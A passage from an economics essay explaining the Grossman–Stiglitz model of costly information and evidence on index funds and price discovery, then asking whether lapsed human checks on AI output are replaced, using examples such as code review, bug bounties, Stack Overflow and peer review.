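shares held = (θ − P)/(a·σ_ε²)

Here a is her risk aversion, and σ_ε² is the variance of the part she can't learn. She holds fewer shares if she dislikes risk more or if more remains uncertain. If P is above θ, the result is negative, meaning she bets on a fall.

Price informativeness, I, is the share of the variance in θ that a watcher can account for from the price alone. If a fraction λ of traders pay, σ_x is the standard deviation of supply per trader, and σ_θ is the standard deviation of θ, then

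I = 1/(1 + m), where m = (a·σ_ε²·σ_x / (λ·σ_θ))²

If more traders pay, their combined trading responds more strongly to the bookings, so m falls and I rises. More noise raises m and lowers I.

### Paying until it stops being worthwhile

Informed traders profit by buying when the share is too cheap and selling when it is too expensive. Grossman and Stiglitz give two reasons why this becomes less rewarding as more traders pay. The price reveals more of the secret to everyone else, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed people to trade with. In the example they solve exactly, the comparison between paying and watching depends on the number of informed traders only through the price's informativeness. It follows from their equations that the most a trader would pay for the data is

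ln(1 + n(1 − I)) / 2a

The symbol n measures the quality of the information as the variance of the part a trader can learn, divided by the variance of the part she can't. In the airline example, both variances are 100, so n = 1. The expression 1 + n(1 − I) is the ratio of the watchers' uncertainty to the informed traders' uncertainty. If the price reveals everything, I is 1, the two groups face the same uncertainty, and the data are worth nothing.

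For example, suppose each trader would pay about $4.55 to avoid a fifty-fifty bet to win or lose $100, which determines a. Suppose also that there is enough noise that I is 0.5 when 10% of traders pay for the information.

| Traders who pay | Price informativeness (I) | Most a trader would pay for the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $380 |
| 10% | 0.50 | $222 |
| 20% | 0.80 | $100 |
| 30% | 0.90 | $52 |
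| 100% | 0.99 | $5 |

If only 10% of traders pay, the data are worth $222 and cost $100, so others start paying. If 30% pay, the data are worth $52, so some stop. The market settles at 20%, where paying for the data and just watching the price are equally good. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", because the share's price is always somewhat wrong and traders who buy the data recover the cost by trading on the error.

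Setting the value of the data equal to c and solving for I gives the model's central result:

I = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

In the example, n is 1 and e^(2ac) is 1.2, so I = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A watcher who ignored the price would face a variance of 200. Using the price reduces it to 120, and buying the data would reduce it to 100. The drop from 120 to 100 is just enough to justify spending $100 on the data.

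If the data cost $50 instead, e^(2ac) falls to the square root of 1.2, or about 1.095, and I rises to about 0.905. The share of traders who pay rises from 20% to about 31%. The formula applies only when some traders pay and others don't. In this example, everybody pays if the data cost less than about $5, and nobody pays if the data cost more than $380.

The value of I shows how much of the bookings data a watcher can recover from the price. The bookings explain only half of the uncertainty about the share's value, so a high I does not make the price a good forecast. With I at 0.8, the price accounts for 40% of that uncertainty, and a perfectly informative price would account for only 50%.

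### Why counting informed traders is misleading

The formula for I does not include the amount of noise, which is surprising because noise hides the bookings from the watchers. Suppose the random swings in supply double. If 20% of traders still pay, I falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But the data are then worth $222 to anyone who doesn't have them, so more traders pay until 40% do, which brings I back to 0.8. Grossman and Stiglitz describe this exact offset as remarkable.

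The offset works only while there are watchers left to switch to paying. In the example, everybody pays once the swings in supply are five times their original size. If they grow to ten times that size, nobody is left to start paying, so I falls to 0.5.

Better information can also reduce the number of people who buy it. This can happen if the bookings become a better guide to the airline's value while the total uncertainty about that value and the $100 cost stay the same.

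| Uncertainty that bookings explain | Quality of information (n) | Traders who pay | Price informativeness (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 12.6% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.9% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.2% | 0.998 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1.0% | 0.9998 |

The fraction of traders who pay rises at first and then falls towards zero, while the price becomes almost perfectly informative. A trader who is nearly certain of the share's value takes very large positions. When the bookings explain 99% of the uncertainty, she buys 50 times as many shares for a given mispricing as when they explain half. A few such traders are enough to move the price close to θ, so others have little reason to pay.

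The share of informed traders is therefore a poor measure of how informative prices are. In the table, 12.6% of traders pay when I is 0.20, and 9.9% pay when it is 0.98. A fall in the number of people doing research, which critics blame on index funds, could mean that prices have become less informative or that the remaining researchers have become very good, and finding out which requires measuring how informative prices are.

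### What happens without noise

Reducing the noise doesn't make prices more informative either, as long as some noise remains. If the swings in supply shrink to a tenth of their original size, the share of traders who pay falls from 20% to 2%, and I stays at 0.8. If they shrink to a hundredth, the share falls to 0.2%. If the noise disappears, the market has no equilibrium.

With no noise, the price moves only when informed traders act on the bookings. If anyone pays to see the bookings, the watchers can work them out exactly from the price. An informed trader could then save $100 by watching instead. She assumes the price would be just as informative without her, because she is one of very many. Every other informed trader reasons the same way, so they all stop paying.

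But if nobody pays, the price contains no information about the bookings. The data are then worth $380 to the first trader who buys them and cost only $100, so somebody buys them. The price then reveals the bookings again and paying becomes pointless, so neither situation can last.

This impossibility result holds only if the first buyer would find the information worth its cost. If the data cost more than $380, nobody wants them even when nobody else has them, and the market can reach an equilibrium in which everyone is uninformed. Grossman and Stiglitz write the condition as e^(ac) < √(1 + n) and prove that a market without noise has no equilibrium if and only if it holds.

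They also prove that no equilibrium exists if the information is perfect, meaning that ε has no variance. This holds whatever the information costs, because a trader who alone knew the share's exact value could make a riskless profit on as many shares as she liked. Real traders can't borrow without limit, so this result seems less relevant to real markets.

New markets can remove noise too. Suppose traders could also bet on whether the airline's shares will end the year above their average value. The price of this bet would also depend on the bookings, so watchers could generally work out the bookings by comparing it with the share price, and they would have no reason to pay for the data. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that costly information can survive only because trading is costly too, which limits how many markets exist.

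They also find that trade nearly disappears as the noise shrinks or the information becomes very precise. People in the model trade mainly because their beliefs differ. When the price reveals almost everything, their beliefs differ little, so a market close to perfect efficiency would have very little trade.

Eugene Fama, who popularised the efficient markets hypothesis, accepted much of this argument. In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), he called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. He kept it as a benchmark but described a weaker version as more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. The Grossman–Stiglitz model is compatible with the weaker version because informed traders in the model earn just enough to cover their costs.

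### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Grossman and Stiglitz proposed seven conjectures about markets in general but could prove them only for one example. In that example, all traders have the same risk aversion, which does not change with their wealth. They can all learn the same fact at the same cost, the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions, and everyone understands how prices relate to outcomes. The exact offset between noise and informed traders depends on these details. The claim that a trader won't pay for what she can read from the price for free applies much more generally, though it has exceptions.

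*The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Muendler, 2007) shows that investors may still buy information that the price fully reveals if there are only a few of them. Each investor can't assume that the price will be just as informative if she stops paying, so she may buy the information for her own benefit even though the others get it for free. The result requires investors who hold roughly average portfolios and can change how much they invest in total. It fails when there are infinitely many investors, each too small to affect the price.

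Another exception is when the same asset is worth different amounts to different people. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) gives the example of banks bidding for cash at a central bank's auction. Each bank's valuation depends partly on market conditions that affect every bank and partly on its own need for cash. The auction price can combine everyone's information about market conditions, but a bank can't learn its own needs from it. The bank therefore still has a reason to pay for information, even without noise. That reason weakens as the banks' valuations become more alike, and once they are similar enough, the Grossman–Stiglitz problem returns.

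In a recent draft, *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, Breugem (2026) goes further and argues that noise is unnecessary even when the asset is worth the same to everyone. Breugem traces the impossibility result to the assumption that wealth does not affect risk-taking. Under that assumption, the price combines traders' opinions in a way that preserves their total evidence, which it does not do under other common assumptions.

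For example, suppose three equally wealthy traders bet on whether an event will happen. In one case, one trader has evidence that makes it 90% likely, and the other two have none, so they put it at 50%. In the other case, each has weaker evidence that makes it about 67.5% likely. If the pieces of evidence are independent, they combine to 90% in both cases. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that traders don't take more risk as they get richer. Under that assumption, and before the traders learn anything from the price, the price implies 67.5% in both cases, and anyone who knows the rule can work back to 90%. If traders instead have log utility, which means they take more risk as they get richer, the price is the simple average of their opinions, about 63% in the first case and 67.5% in the second. Because the same total evidence now produces different prices, nobody can tell from the price alone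 how much evidence there is.

Breugem calculates that this effect survives when traders also learn from the price, and so that private information keeps its value. One reason to doubt this is that one trader's gain in his market is another's loss, so their average gains must add up to zero. A trader who dislikes risk bets only if she expects to gain, and traders who all interpret the price correctly can't all be right to expect a gain. They should therefore refuse to bet, and private information earns nothing if nobody can trade on it. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published a version of this argument in 1982. Breugem holds that his traders escape it, but the argument does not depend on how their wealth affects their appetite for risk.

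That is also why noise matters so much in the original model. People who sell because they need cash have a reason to trade even at a poor price. Without them, or others who trade for reasons unrelated to information, informed traders have nobody to profit from.

### Laboratory markets

Economists have tested these ideas by having volunteers trade invented assets for real money. *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices* (Halim, Riyanto and Roy, 2017) describes two 1992 experiments, one by Copeland and Friedman and the other by Sunder, in which traders submitted sealed bids for perfect information. Its price fell towards zero, as the theory predicts when uninformed traders can easily infer the information from the market. Copeland and Friedman found that prices did not reveal the information in more complex markets.

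Other results fit the model less well. In *Experimental asset markets with endogenous choice of costly asymmetric information* (Huber, Angerer and Kirchler, 2010), traders chose among five levels of information, four of which cost money. Prices were less efficient when information cost more, as the formula implies. But traders with no information earned the highest net returns, whereas in equilibrium they should earn the same as those who pay. Traders with a middling amount of information did worst, even before subtracting what they had paid. Over time, traders learned to buy either all the information or none.

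*An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets* (Page and Siemroth, 2017) also found that traders bought too much information. On average, informed traders lost money after paying for it, and these losses did not shrink with experience. The more information they bought, the closer prices came to the asset's true value. So prices can be more informative than the model predicts if people overestimate what their research will earn. Relying on this seems risky, since people outside a laboratory can stop doing research that keeps losing them money.

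Traders can benefit from someone else's research through direct sharing as well as through prices. Halim and colleagues ran markets with 192 students in Singapore, who could buy imperfect clues about which of two equally likely states was the true one. In some markets, the software automatically shared each trader's clues with the people connected to her. When all traders were connected to each other, the proportion who bought no clues was about 55% higher than when nobody shared.

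Sharing made prices reflect a larger fraction of the clues that traders had bought, but it also led traders to buy fewer clues, so prices were no better overall at predicting the true state. Traders still earned more on average because they spent less on information. Traders in such a market therefore have no obvious reason to complain, even though the group as a whole knows less.

### Too much research or too little

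None of this shows how much information a market ought to have. Grossman and Stiglitz ended their paper by saying that they had not considered the social benefits of information or whether efficient prices would be desirable. In the airline example with 1,000 traders, 200 of them pay $100 each to learn the same fact, a total of $20,000. With a tenth of the noise, only 20 would pay, and the price would be just as informative for a total of $2,000.

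In *The Revolution of Information Economics*, a 2017 retrospective on the field, Stiglitz argued that the private reward for information can be larger or smaller than its value to society. If a worker proves that she is more able than her colleagues, her wages rise and theirs fall, so much of her gain comes at their expense. In other cases, many people benefit from information that only one person paid for, so people gather too little of it.

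Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find two opposing problems in a single market. Traders who act on their own information make prices more informative for everyone, but nobody pays them for this, which leads them to respond too weakly to what they know. Their information also contains errors, which move the price and lead other traders to buy the wrong amounts. Traders don't bear the cost of those mistakes, which leads them to respond too strongly. Depending on which effect is larger, they may trade too much or too little on their information, and they may also gather too much or too little of it.

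This is hard to correct with taxes or subsidies. Pavan and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, no tax or subsidy based only on prices and how much each person trades can get traders both to gather the right amount of information and to use it well. A simple tax on every transaction can make things worse. A government can solve both problems by taxing or subsidising what each trader spends on gathering information, if it can verify that spending. If it can't, it can instead make each trader's tax depend on the total volume of trade in the market.

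## What index funds have done to price discovery

The Grossman–Stiglitz model predicts that when some traders stop paying for information, the information becomes more valuable and other traders start paying for it. The growth of index investing has been a very large test of this prediction. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to each company's market value, without researching whether they are worth their price. Its investors rely on others for price discovery, the process by which trading brings information about a company into its share price. Economists call this free-riding because index investors benefit from the information without helping to pay for it.

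### How much of the market is passive

Index funds held 19% of the US stock market by value at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015, according to *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026), a yearbook from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. Over the same period, the share held by actively managed funds fell from 18% to 11%. Index funds therefore hold nearly two-thirds of the money in US stock funds, a figure that people sometimes mistake for their share of the whole market.

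The 19% figure understates how much of the market is passive, because most shares belong to investors other than funds. A pension fund or insurer can copy an index by buying the shares directly. Some managers who call themselves active also hold almost the same shares as the index, a practice known as closet indexing.

Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon found a way to estimate this hidden indexing. When a company joins an index, everyone who tracks that index has to buy its shares at about the same time. In *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, Sammon (2022) gives the example of Lumentum, which switched indexes in June 2020. About 1.5 million of its shares normally traded each day. On the day of the switch, exchange-traded index funds needed to trade 2.5 million shares, but total trading reached 12.6 million, which suggests that many other investors were tracking the same indexes.

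Chinco and Sammon used trading of this kind to estimate that passive investors held 33.3% of the US market in 2021, about twice the share held by index funds, as Powell reports in *How much passive investing is too much?* If that ratio still held at the end of 2025, the passive share would be about 38%. In a discussion of *The Passive-Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is*, Loualiche (2023) notes that the method could overstate the total because the same shares can change hands several times in a day. Sammon replies that about three-quarters of the trading on such days happens at the market's close, which leaves little time for shares to change hands repeatedly.

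*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) also finds a high passive share, using a different method. It counts investors as passive if their holdings do not respond to prices. By this measure, the passive share rose from 19% in 2001 to 41% in 2020.

### Less research, but no measurable harm to prices

Companies with many passive owners differ in other ways from companies with few, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. *On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2022) instead uses a rule that changes a company's owners without changing its business. The Russell 1000 index contains roughly the 1,000 largest US companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. Index funds own a larger percentage of each company in the Russell 2000, so a company that drops from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 gains passive owners.

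Since 2007, a company has switched indexes only if its market value has moved well past the cutoff. Coles and colleagues compared companies that moved just far enough to switch with companies that fell just short. For example, one company might switch after losing 12.1% of its value while a similar one stays after losing 12%. They made this comparison every year from 2007 to 2016 and followed each company for a year before and after.

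| | Switched to the Russell 2000 | Switched to the Russell 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds' share of the company | up 2.1 points | down 1.0 point |
| Google searches for the stock | −4% | +4% |
| Views of the company's official filings | −22% | +22% |
| Analyst reports | −10% | +15% |

The changes in Google searches could be due to chance, and the other two falls in the first column are only borderline significant. But the second column covers different companies and shows the opposite pattern, which makes the results more convincing. The size of the effect on filings is less certain, because Coles and colleagues report a fall of 14.1% in their summary and about 22% in their detailed results.

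Coles and colleagues then tested whether prices had become less efficient. If past price movements don't help to predict future ones, the variance of a share's price changes over four days should be four times the variance over one day. They checked how far each share departed from this pattern. They also used a score based on 11 known types of mispricing, and measured whether prices kept drifting after a company announced its earnings, which would mean that traders had been slow to absorb the news. They found no significant change in any of these measures.

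In a version of the Grossman–Stiglitz model that includes index investors, prices stay just as informative even when 99% of investors use index funds. In the original model, prices become less informative when there are fewer informed traders, unless something else changes too. One possibility is that noise also falls, because some of the people who switch to index funds used to trade on hunches.

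The finding of no change is weaker evidence than it appears. The tests could reliably detect changes of between a sixth and a third of the standard deviation across companies, but the switches changed index-fund ownership by only one or two percentage points. If a two-point rise made prices worse by a tenth of a standard deviation, the tests would probably miss it. If the effect grows in proportion, a 20-point rise would then make prices worse by a full standard deviation.

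Coles and colleagues also point out that the average company's index-fund ownership rose from 2% to 11% between 2007 and 2016, while prices overall moved slightly closer to the pattern expected of an efficient market. This makes a disaster unlikely but doesn't rule out moderate harm, because other changes, such as faster computers and better data, may have improved prices over the same years. The researchers caution that their results from medium-sized companies may not apply to other companies or to much higher levels of indexing.

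### Less information before earnings announcements

If investors have studied a company well, its share price should already reflect much of the news by the time the company announces its earnings. Sammon (2025) estimates that the rise in passive ownership over 30 years reduced the information in prices before these announcements by about a quarter of its average level. That is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, because companies differ a great deal on this measure.

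The 2022 version describes how he reached this kind of estimate. He examined US shares from 1990 to 2018, and separately studied companies that joined the S&P 500 or moved from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000. For the companies that changed index, he compared announcements in the five years before the change with those in the five years after.

One of his measures is the share of a year's price volatility that falls on the few days when a company reports earnings. A higher share suggests that investors knew less beforehand. Across all companies in the data, a 15-point rise in passive ownership went with a 5.9-point increase in this share. The share actually rose by about 15 points between the 1990s and the 2010s, so passive ownership would account for roughly 40% of that rise.

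The effect appears in all three comparisons, but its size varies. The estimated effect on this measure per percentage point of passive ownership is about the same for Russell switches as for all companies, but almost five times as large for S&P 500 additions. Joining the S&P 500 probably changes more than the number of index funds that own a company. Coles and colleagues raise a similar concern about the Russell indexes. Some analysts may cover only companies in one index, so switching indexes could change how much research a company receives even if its passive ownership stayed the same.

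Sammon also found signs of less research. A 15-percentage-point rise in passive ownership was associated with about 1.7 fewer analyst forecasts per company, compared with an average of 8.6. Both studies therefore find that passive ownership reduces research, and they differ only on whether this makes prices less informative.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies probably disagree mainly because they measure the price at different times. Suppose a company's earnings justify a rise in its share price from $100 to $110. If many investors have researched the company, the price might reach $106 before the earnings announcement and $110 on the day. If fewer have, it might reach only $103 beforehand and then jump to $110.

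The second price would be less informative by Sammon's measures. The drift measure used by Coles and colleagues wouldn't detect the difference, because it starts three trading days after the announcement, when both prices are $110. The larger jump wouldn't necessarily affect their other measures, because nobody could have predicted it from past prices. The market in the second case absorbs public news just as quickly, but its price reflects less of the news before the announcement. Anyone who sold at $103 the day before the announcement lost $7 a share, compared with $4 for someone who sold at $106.

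The time span may matter too. Coles and colleagues compared one year before a switch with one year after, while Sammon used five years. Analysts may take several years to drop a company, and prices may take even longer to become less informative. But a longer comparison also gives unrelated changes more time to affect the result.

The choice of companies can't explain the whole disagreement between the two studies. Sammon's S&P 500 additions involve larger companies and cover years before 2007, but both studies use the same Russell rule, and Sammon finds a loss with that rule as well.

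The effect Sammon reports may also be too small for Coles and colleagues to have detected. If a rise of about 15 points in passive ownership caused the loss he reports, a sixth of a standard deviation, a two-point rise would cause a loss of about one forty-fifth of a standard deviation. The smallest effect that Coles and colleagues could reliably detect was more than seven times as large. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different measures, but it shows that their finding of no change is consistent with a loss of the size Sammon estimates.

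### How much other investors make up

Haddad and colleagues tried to measure replacement directly. They used the quarterly holdings that large US institutions report to regulators to estimate each investor's demand elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the investor increases a holding when its price falls by 1%. A passive investor has an elasticity of zero. Active investors with high elasticity limit mispricing because they buy heavily when a share looks cheap and sell when it looks expensive.

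The researchers compared how the same investor trades shares that others trade aggressively with how she trades shares that others don't. When the market's average elasticity falls by 0.1, an investor raises her own by about 0.3.

For example, suppose 100 equally large investors each have an elasticity of 1, and 30 of them become passive. If the other 70 don't react, the market's average falls to 0.70. If they react as estimated, each raises her elasticity to about 1.29, which brings the average back to about 0.90 and makes up about two-thirds of the loss.

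Haddad and colleagues estimate that the active share of the market fell from 81% to 59% between 2001 and 2020, and that this made demand for individual shares 11% less elastic after allowing for other investors' reactions. By their calculation, buying $1 of a company's shares now raises its total market value by about $2.80, up from $2.50. If only index funds count as passive, elasticity fell by 6.3%.

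The two-thirds figure is an estimate from a complicated model. In an earlier version from 2021, Haddad and colleagues estimated that other investors offset only half of the loss and that elasticity had fallen by 15%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Passive Investing Spreads, Overall Market Becomes Less Competitive*. In the later version, they tried 13 variations on their main method and got estimates of the offset between about 61% and 69%. They also studied Russell switches separately and got a similar result.

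The average elasticity of demand fell from 0.41 to 0.27 over the period, a drop of about a third. Passive investing caused part of the decline, but active investors also became less responsive to prices after 2007, so attributing the whole decline to index funds would overstate their effect.

The estimate also concerns trading, so it does not mean that other investors replace two-thirds of the lost research. An investor can respond more strongly to prices without learning anything new about the company. In the data, shares with more elastic demand have less volatile prices. Their prices also seem more informative, but that relationship is too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

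Several things could prevent full replacement. Research costs money, and rules limit how far many fund managers can depart from an index. Investors may also not notice that others have stopped competing with them. As a result, even a profitable opportunity can go unused for a long time.

### How passive ownership could improve prices

Passive ownership can also change how companies behave, and *More Risk, More Information* (Buss and Sundaresan, 2020) models how this can make prices more informative. When passive investors hold more of a company, active investors hold fewer of its shares and bear less of its risk, so they accept a lower return. The company can then raise money more cheaply, and it invests more in risky projects. This makes its future earnings harder to predict and research into them more valuable, so active investors do more research and the price reflects more information.

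This result comes from comparing companies with different levels of passive ownership. When passive investing grows across the whole market, prices become more informative if the new passive investors were previously uninformed, but less informative for most companies if those investors used to do research.

An earlier version of the paper reported that shares with high passive ownership tended to have more informative prices. This is weak evidence for the model, because large companies tend to have both more passive owners and more informative prices for other reasons. The studies of companies that switched indexes deal with this problem better, and they found that research declined after passive ownership rose.

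A more informative price can also leave investors just as uncertain. In the airline example from the Grossman–Stiglitz model, doubling the variance that bookings explain would raise price informativeness from 0.8 to 0.9. But the variance the price leaves unexplained would stay the same, since 20% of 100 equals 10% of 200. Passive ownership could therefore raise the standard measure without bringing prices closer to what companies are worth.

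### The amount of active money

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, argues that the passive share is the wrong thing to measure. He compares passive investors to the audience at a play and says prices depend on the people who are still trading. *Don't Blame Indexing for Your Problems* (Lamont, 2026) concludes that no level of passive ownership short of 100% obviously makes a market dysfunctional. This argument does not obviously serve Lamont's employer, an active manager that might be expected to blame index funds for its difficulties.

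The essay's original version, from 2024, compares two imagined countries.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stock market | $100 billion | $36 trillion |
| Passive share | 0% | 99.7% |
| Active money | $100 billion | about $100 billion |
| Income per person | $5,000 | $76,000 |

The first country represents the United States in 1970, and the second the United States in 2024 with a hypothetical passive share. Lamont argues that anyone who thinks $100 billion of active money is enough to set sensible prices in the first country should think the same about the second. He adds that it matters who becomes passive. Prices may improve if the 50 worst-informed of 100 investors switch to index funds, but may get worse if the 50 best-informed switch.

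Whether the same amount of active money is enough depends on how many companies active investors have to price. In another of Lamont's examples, 9,900 passive investors with $1 each join 100 active investors with $1 each. The existing companies issue new shares to the newcomers and expand. With ten companies, there is still $10 of active money for each, although the market is now 99% passive.

But the newcomers' money could instead fund 990 new companies of the same size as the old ones. The active investors would then have only 10 cents per company. They would have to spread their research over a hundred times as many companies or ignore most of them. So Lamont's conclusion holds if a market grows because companies get bigger, but not if it grows because there are more of them.

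The US stock market is much closer to the first case. In Lamont's comparison, the second market is 360 times as large as the first, but the number of listed companies has not grown 360-fold. Larger companies are probably harder to understand, since many operate in more countries and sell more products, but a company worth 100 times as much doesn't need 100 times as much research. On this test, Lamont is largely right about shares.

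However, $100 billion of active money would buy much less research in the second country. Income per person is about 15 times as high there, so analysts would probably cost about 15 times as much. If investors spent the same fraction of their money on research, they could pay for only about a fifteenth as many hours. Lamont acknowledges that he has not adjusted his figures for inflation, and doing so weakens the comparison considerably.

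The passive share also matters when passive investors trade. Suppose people in the second country withdraw 0.3% of their index fund money to pay for retirement. The funds have to sell about $108 billion of shares, and active investors would need to roughly double their holdings to buy them. They would probably buy only at much lower prices, even though nothing had happened to the companies. The first country has no passive investors, so it would not face such a sale.

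Some evidence suggests that such flows affect prices. Powell describes a 2025 study by Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, who found that money flowing into S&P 500 index funds raised the prices of the largest companies most. They calculated that, between 1996 and 2020, this made a company that was always among the 50 largest rise 29% more than the index. Their theoretical model predicts a difference of only 0% to 4%, so the true effect may be much smaller. Lamont replies to such arguments that an index fund buys the same percentage of every company, which should raise all their prices equally. That would be true only if other investors were equally willing to sell every company's shares.

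Lamont also points out that, in many models, active investors who keep doing research earn more as their competitors leave, but that this hasn't happened in recent years. In 2025, 79% of active funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices figures that Powell cites. This is evidence against a severe loss of information, which would have created easy profits. But many informed investors don't work for these funds, and the funds' results also depend on their fees and on how the largest companies perform.

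### Whether there is a threshold

These studies suggest that markets make up for much, but not all, of what they lose when investors become passive. The studies don't point to a single level of passive ownership at which price discovery fails. In the model by Coles and colleagues, price discovery doesn't change until almost everyone uses index funds. The estimates by Haddad and colleagues imply a gradual decline, because each time an active investor leaves, fewer remain to react.

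If A is the active share of the market and χ is the strength of investors' reaction, which they estimate at about 3, the proportion of a small further loss that others make up is

χA/(1 + χA)

| Active share of the market | Proportion of a further loss that others make up |
|---|---|
| 81% (2001) | 71% |
| 59% (2020) | 64% |
| 40% | 55% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 5% | 13% |

Only the first two rows fall within the period the researchers studied. The others are based on the assumption that investors would keep reacting as strongly as they do now, which nobody has been able to test. If that assumption is right, a market could pass from strong to weak replacement without any sudden change that would alert investors.

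## Whether lapsed checks on AI get replaced

When passive investors stop responding to stock prices, other investors seem to make up about two-thirds of the lost responsiveness. Research returns to a market because information becomes more valuable as fewer people have it. Premise 4 holds that lapsed checks on AI don't return in this way, but they should if checking becomes more rewarding as fewer people do it.

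| Stock market | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| The share price | The AI's answer |
| An informed trader, who pays for research | A checker, who gathers her own evidence |
| An index investor, who accepts the price | A user who accepts the answer |
| An earnings report, which shows who was right | An error that comes to light |

In an online discussion about how funders evaluate projects, one commenter drew a rule from this parallel, that people should defer more in fields where most others investigate for themselves and investigate more where most others defer. Another participant recognised the Grossman–Stiglitz model in it. The rule makes sense for a venture capitalist investing in young companies, because if her rivals all wait for somebody else to invest first, she can buy cheaply into a good company by doing her own research. But the commenter had the impression that most venture capitalists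 do wait for each other. If so, a large reward for independent research doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

The reward for checking AI can rise in the same way. Suppose the billing company asks two reviewers to check every change, and one of them quietly stops. As before, a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error costs $1,000, and a reviewer bears a tenth of that loss. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, the remaining reviewer's check is now worth five times as much, because it used to make a difference only for the 20% of errors that her colleague missed.

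| AI error rate | Value to the company: colleague checks / has stopped | Value to the reviewer: colleague checks / has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16 / $80 | $1.60 / $8 |
| 2% | $3.20 / $16 | $0.32 / $1.60 |
| 0.5% | $0.80 / $4 | $0.08 / $0.40 |

At an error rate of 10%, the lapse gives the reviewer a reason to start checking, because her benefit rises above the $5 cost. At 2%, the company would want her to step in, but she still gains only $1.60. At 0.5%, replacing the lost check isn't worthwhile for either of them. So the market's mechanism exists in oversight too, but as the error rate falls, the reviewer loses her incentive to replace the check before the company stops needing it.

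### Who gains from finding an error

A trader who discovers that a stock is underpriced can increase her profit by buying more of it. A reviewer who finds a wrong refund can't increase her gain this way, and she keeps little of the money she saves her employer unless her pay scheme rewards finding errors.

Some people gain from finding AI errors. In a lawsuit, each side benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. In 2023, lawyers for the airline Avianca told a New York court that they couldn't find several cases their opponents had cited. ChatGPT had invented them, and the judge fined the opposing lawyers $5,000. Companies also offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. When OpenAI launched its programme in 2023, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws but excluded wrong answers from its models. A rival developer can win customers by showing that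 a competitor's AI makes mistakes, although it has little reason to publicise mistakes its own AI also makes.

These rewards cover only some errors. None of them would lead an outsider to check ordinary refunds at the billing company.

### Whether a correction reaches anyone else

An informed trader changes the price by trading, so everyone who watches the price benefits from her research. But when someone corrects an AI's answer in her own document, the AI's next user benefits only if the correction reaches the developer and the developer uses it to improve the AI.

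Programmers used to share many of their corrections on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) cite a study that found questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. They point out that programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and internal company pages. In that case, people still find errors, but fewer other people can learn from them.

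A lack of feedback also reduces free-riding. If one user's corrections never reach a second user, the second has as much reason to check as if the first hadn't checked. But thousands of people may then separately discover the same mistake while the AI goes on making it. If the developer does use the corrections, everybody gets a better AI, and its lower error rate gives them less reason to check.

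### Whether errors come to light

A trader who was right about an airline's bookings profits when the company reports its earnings. When fewer people check AI, more errors get through, but this attracts new checkers only if people notice the errors. In the billing example, the remaining reviewer may not know that her colleague has stopped checking, because the log still shows two approvals.

In scientific peer review, checking can become scarce without becoming more rewarding. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models researchers who know how good their own work is, an editor who doesn't, and reviewers who volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more scientific knowledge. Before AI, the editor could use a paper's scope as a sign of quality, because weaker researchers found ambitious work hard to imitate. As AI makes papers easier to produce, scope becomes a less reliable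 sign, and reviewers spend a larger share of their time on weak papers. Each hour of reviewing then establishes less knowledge, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours.

In Achim's model, verified knowledge stops growing once technology passes a certain level, and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This result depends on the editor being unable to see quality directly. If she could, making work easier to produce would never reduce reviewing.

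The data fit this account only loosely. According to industry figures that Achim cites, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. If invitations doubled, acceptances barely changed, so reviewers may be doing about as much as before while the number of papers grows. The problem is also older than today's AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

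Some checking of AI is also new. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time also said they spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

Premise 4 is therefore wrong as a general rule. Lapsed checks are likely to return where the checker keeps much of the gain from checking and errors come to light quickly, as in a lawsuit. Routine review inside a company often meets neither condition.

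### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a similar problem in 1988. In his model, people in a changing world could either learn for themselves, which took effort, or copy someone else. Copying spread because it was easier. But once the mix of learners and copiers stabilized, people were on average no better off than if everyone had learned alone, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

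*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* applies this to people who can ask an AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3, so people who find things out themselves end up with 0.7. Asking the AI is free, but the AI learns from what people write, and some of them are repeating what an earlier version told them. If 5% of facts change between versions, the formula in the paper gives these results:

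| People who find things out themselves | AI's accuracy | Average gain from asking the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 83% | 0.83 |
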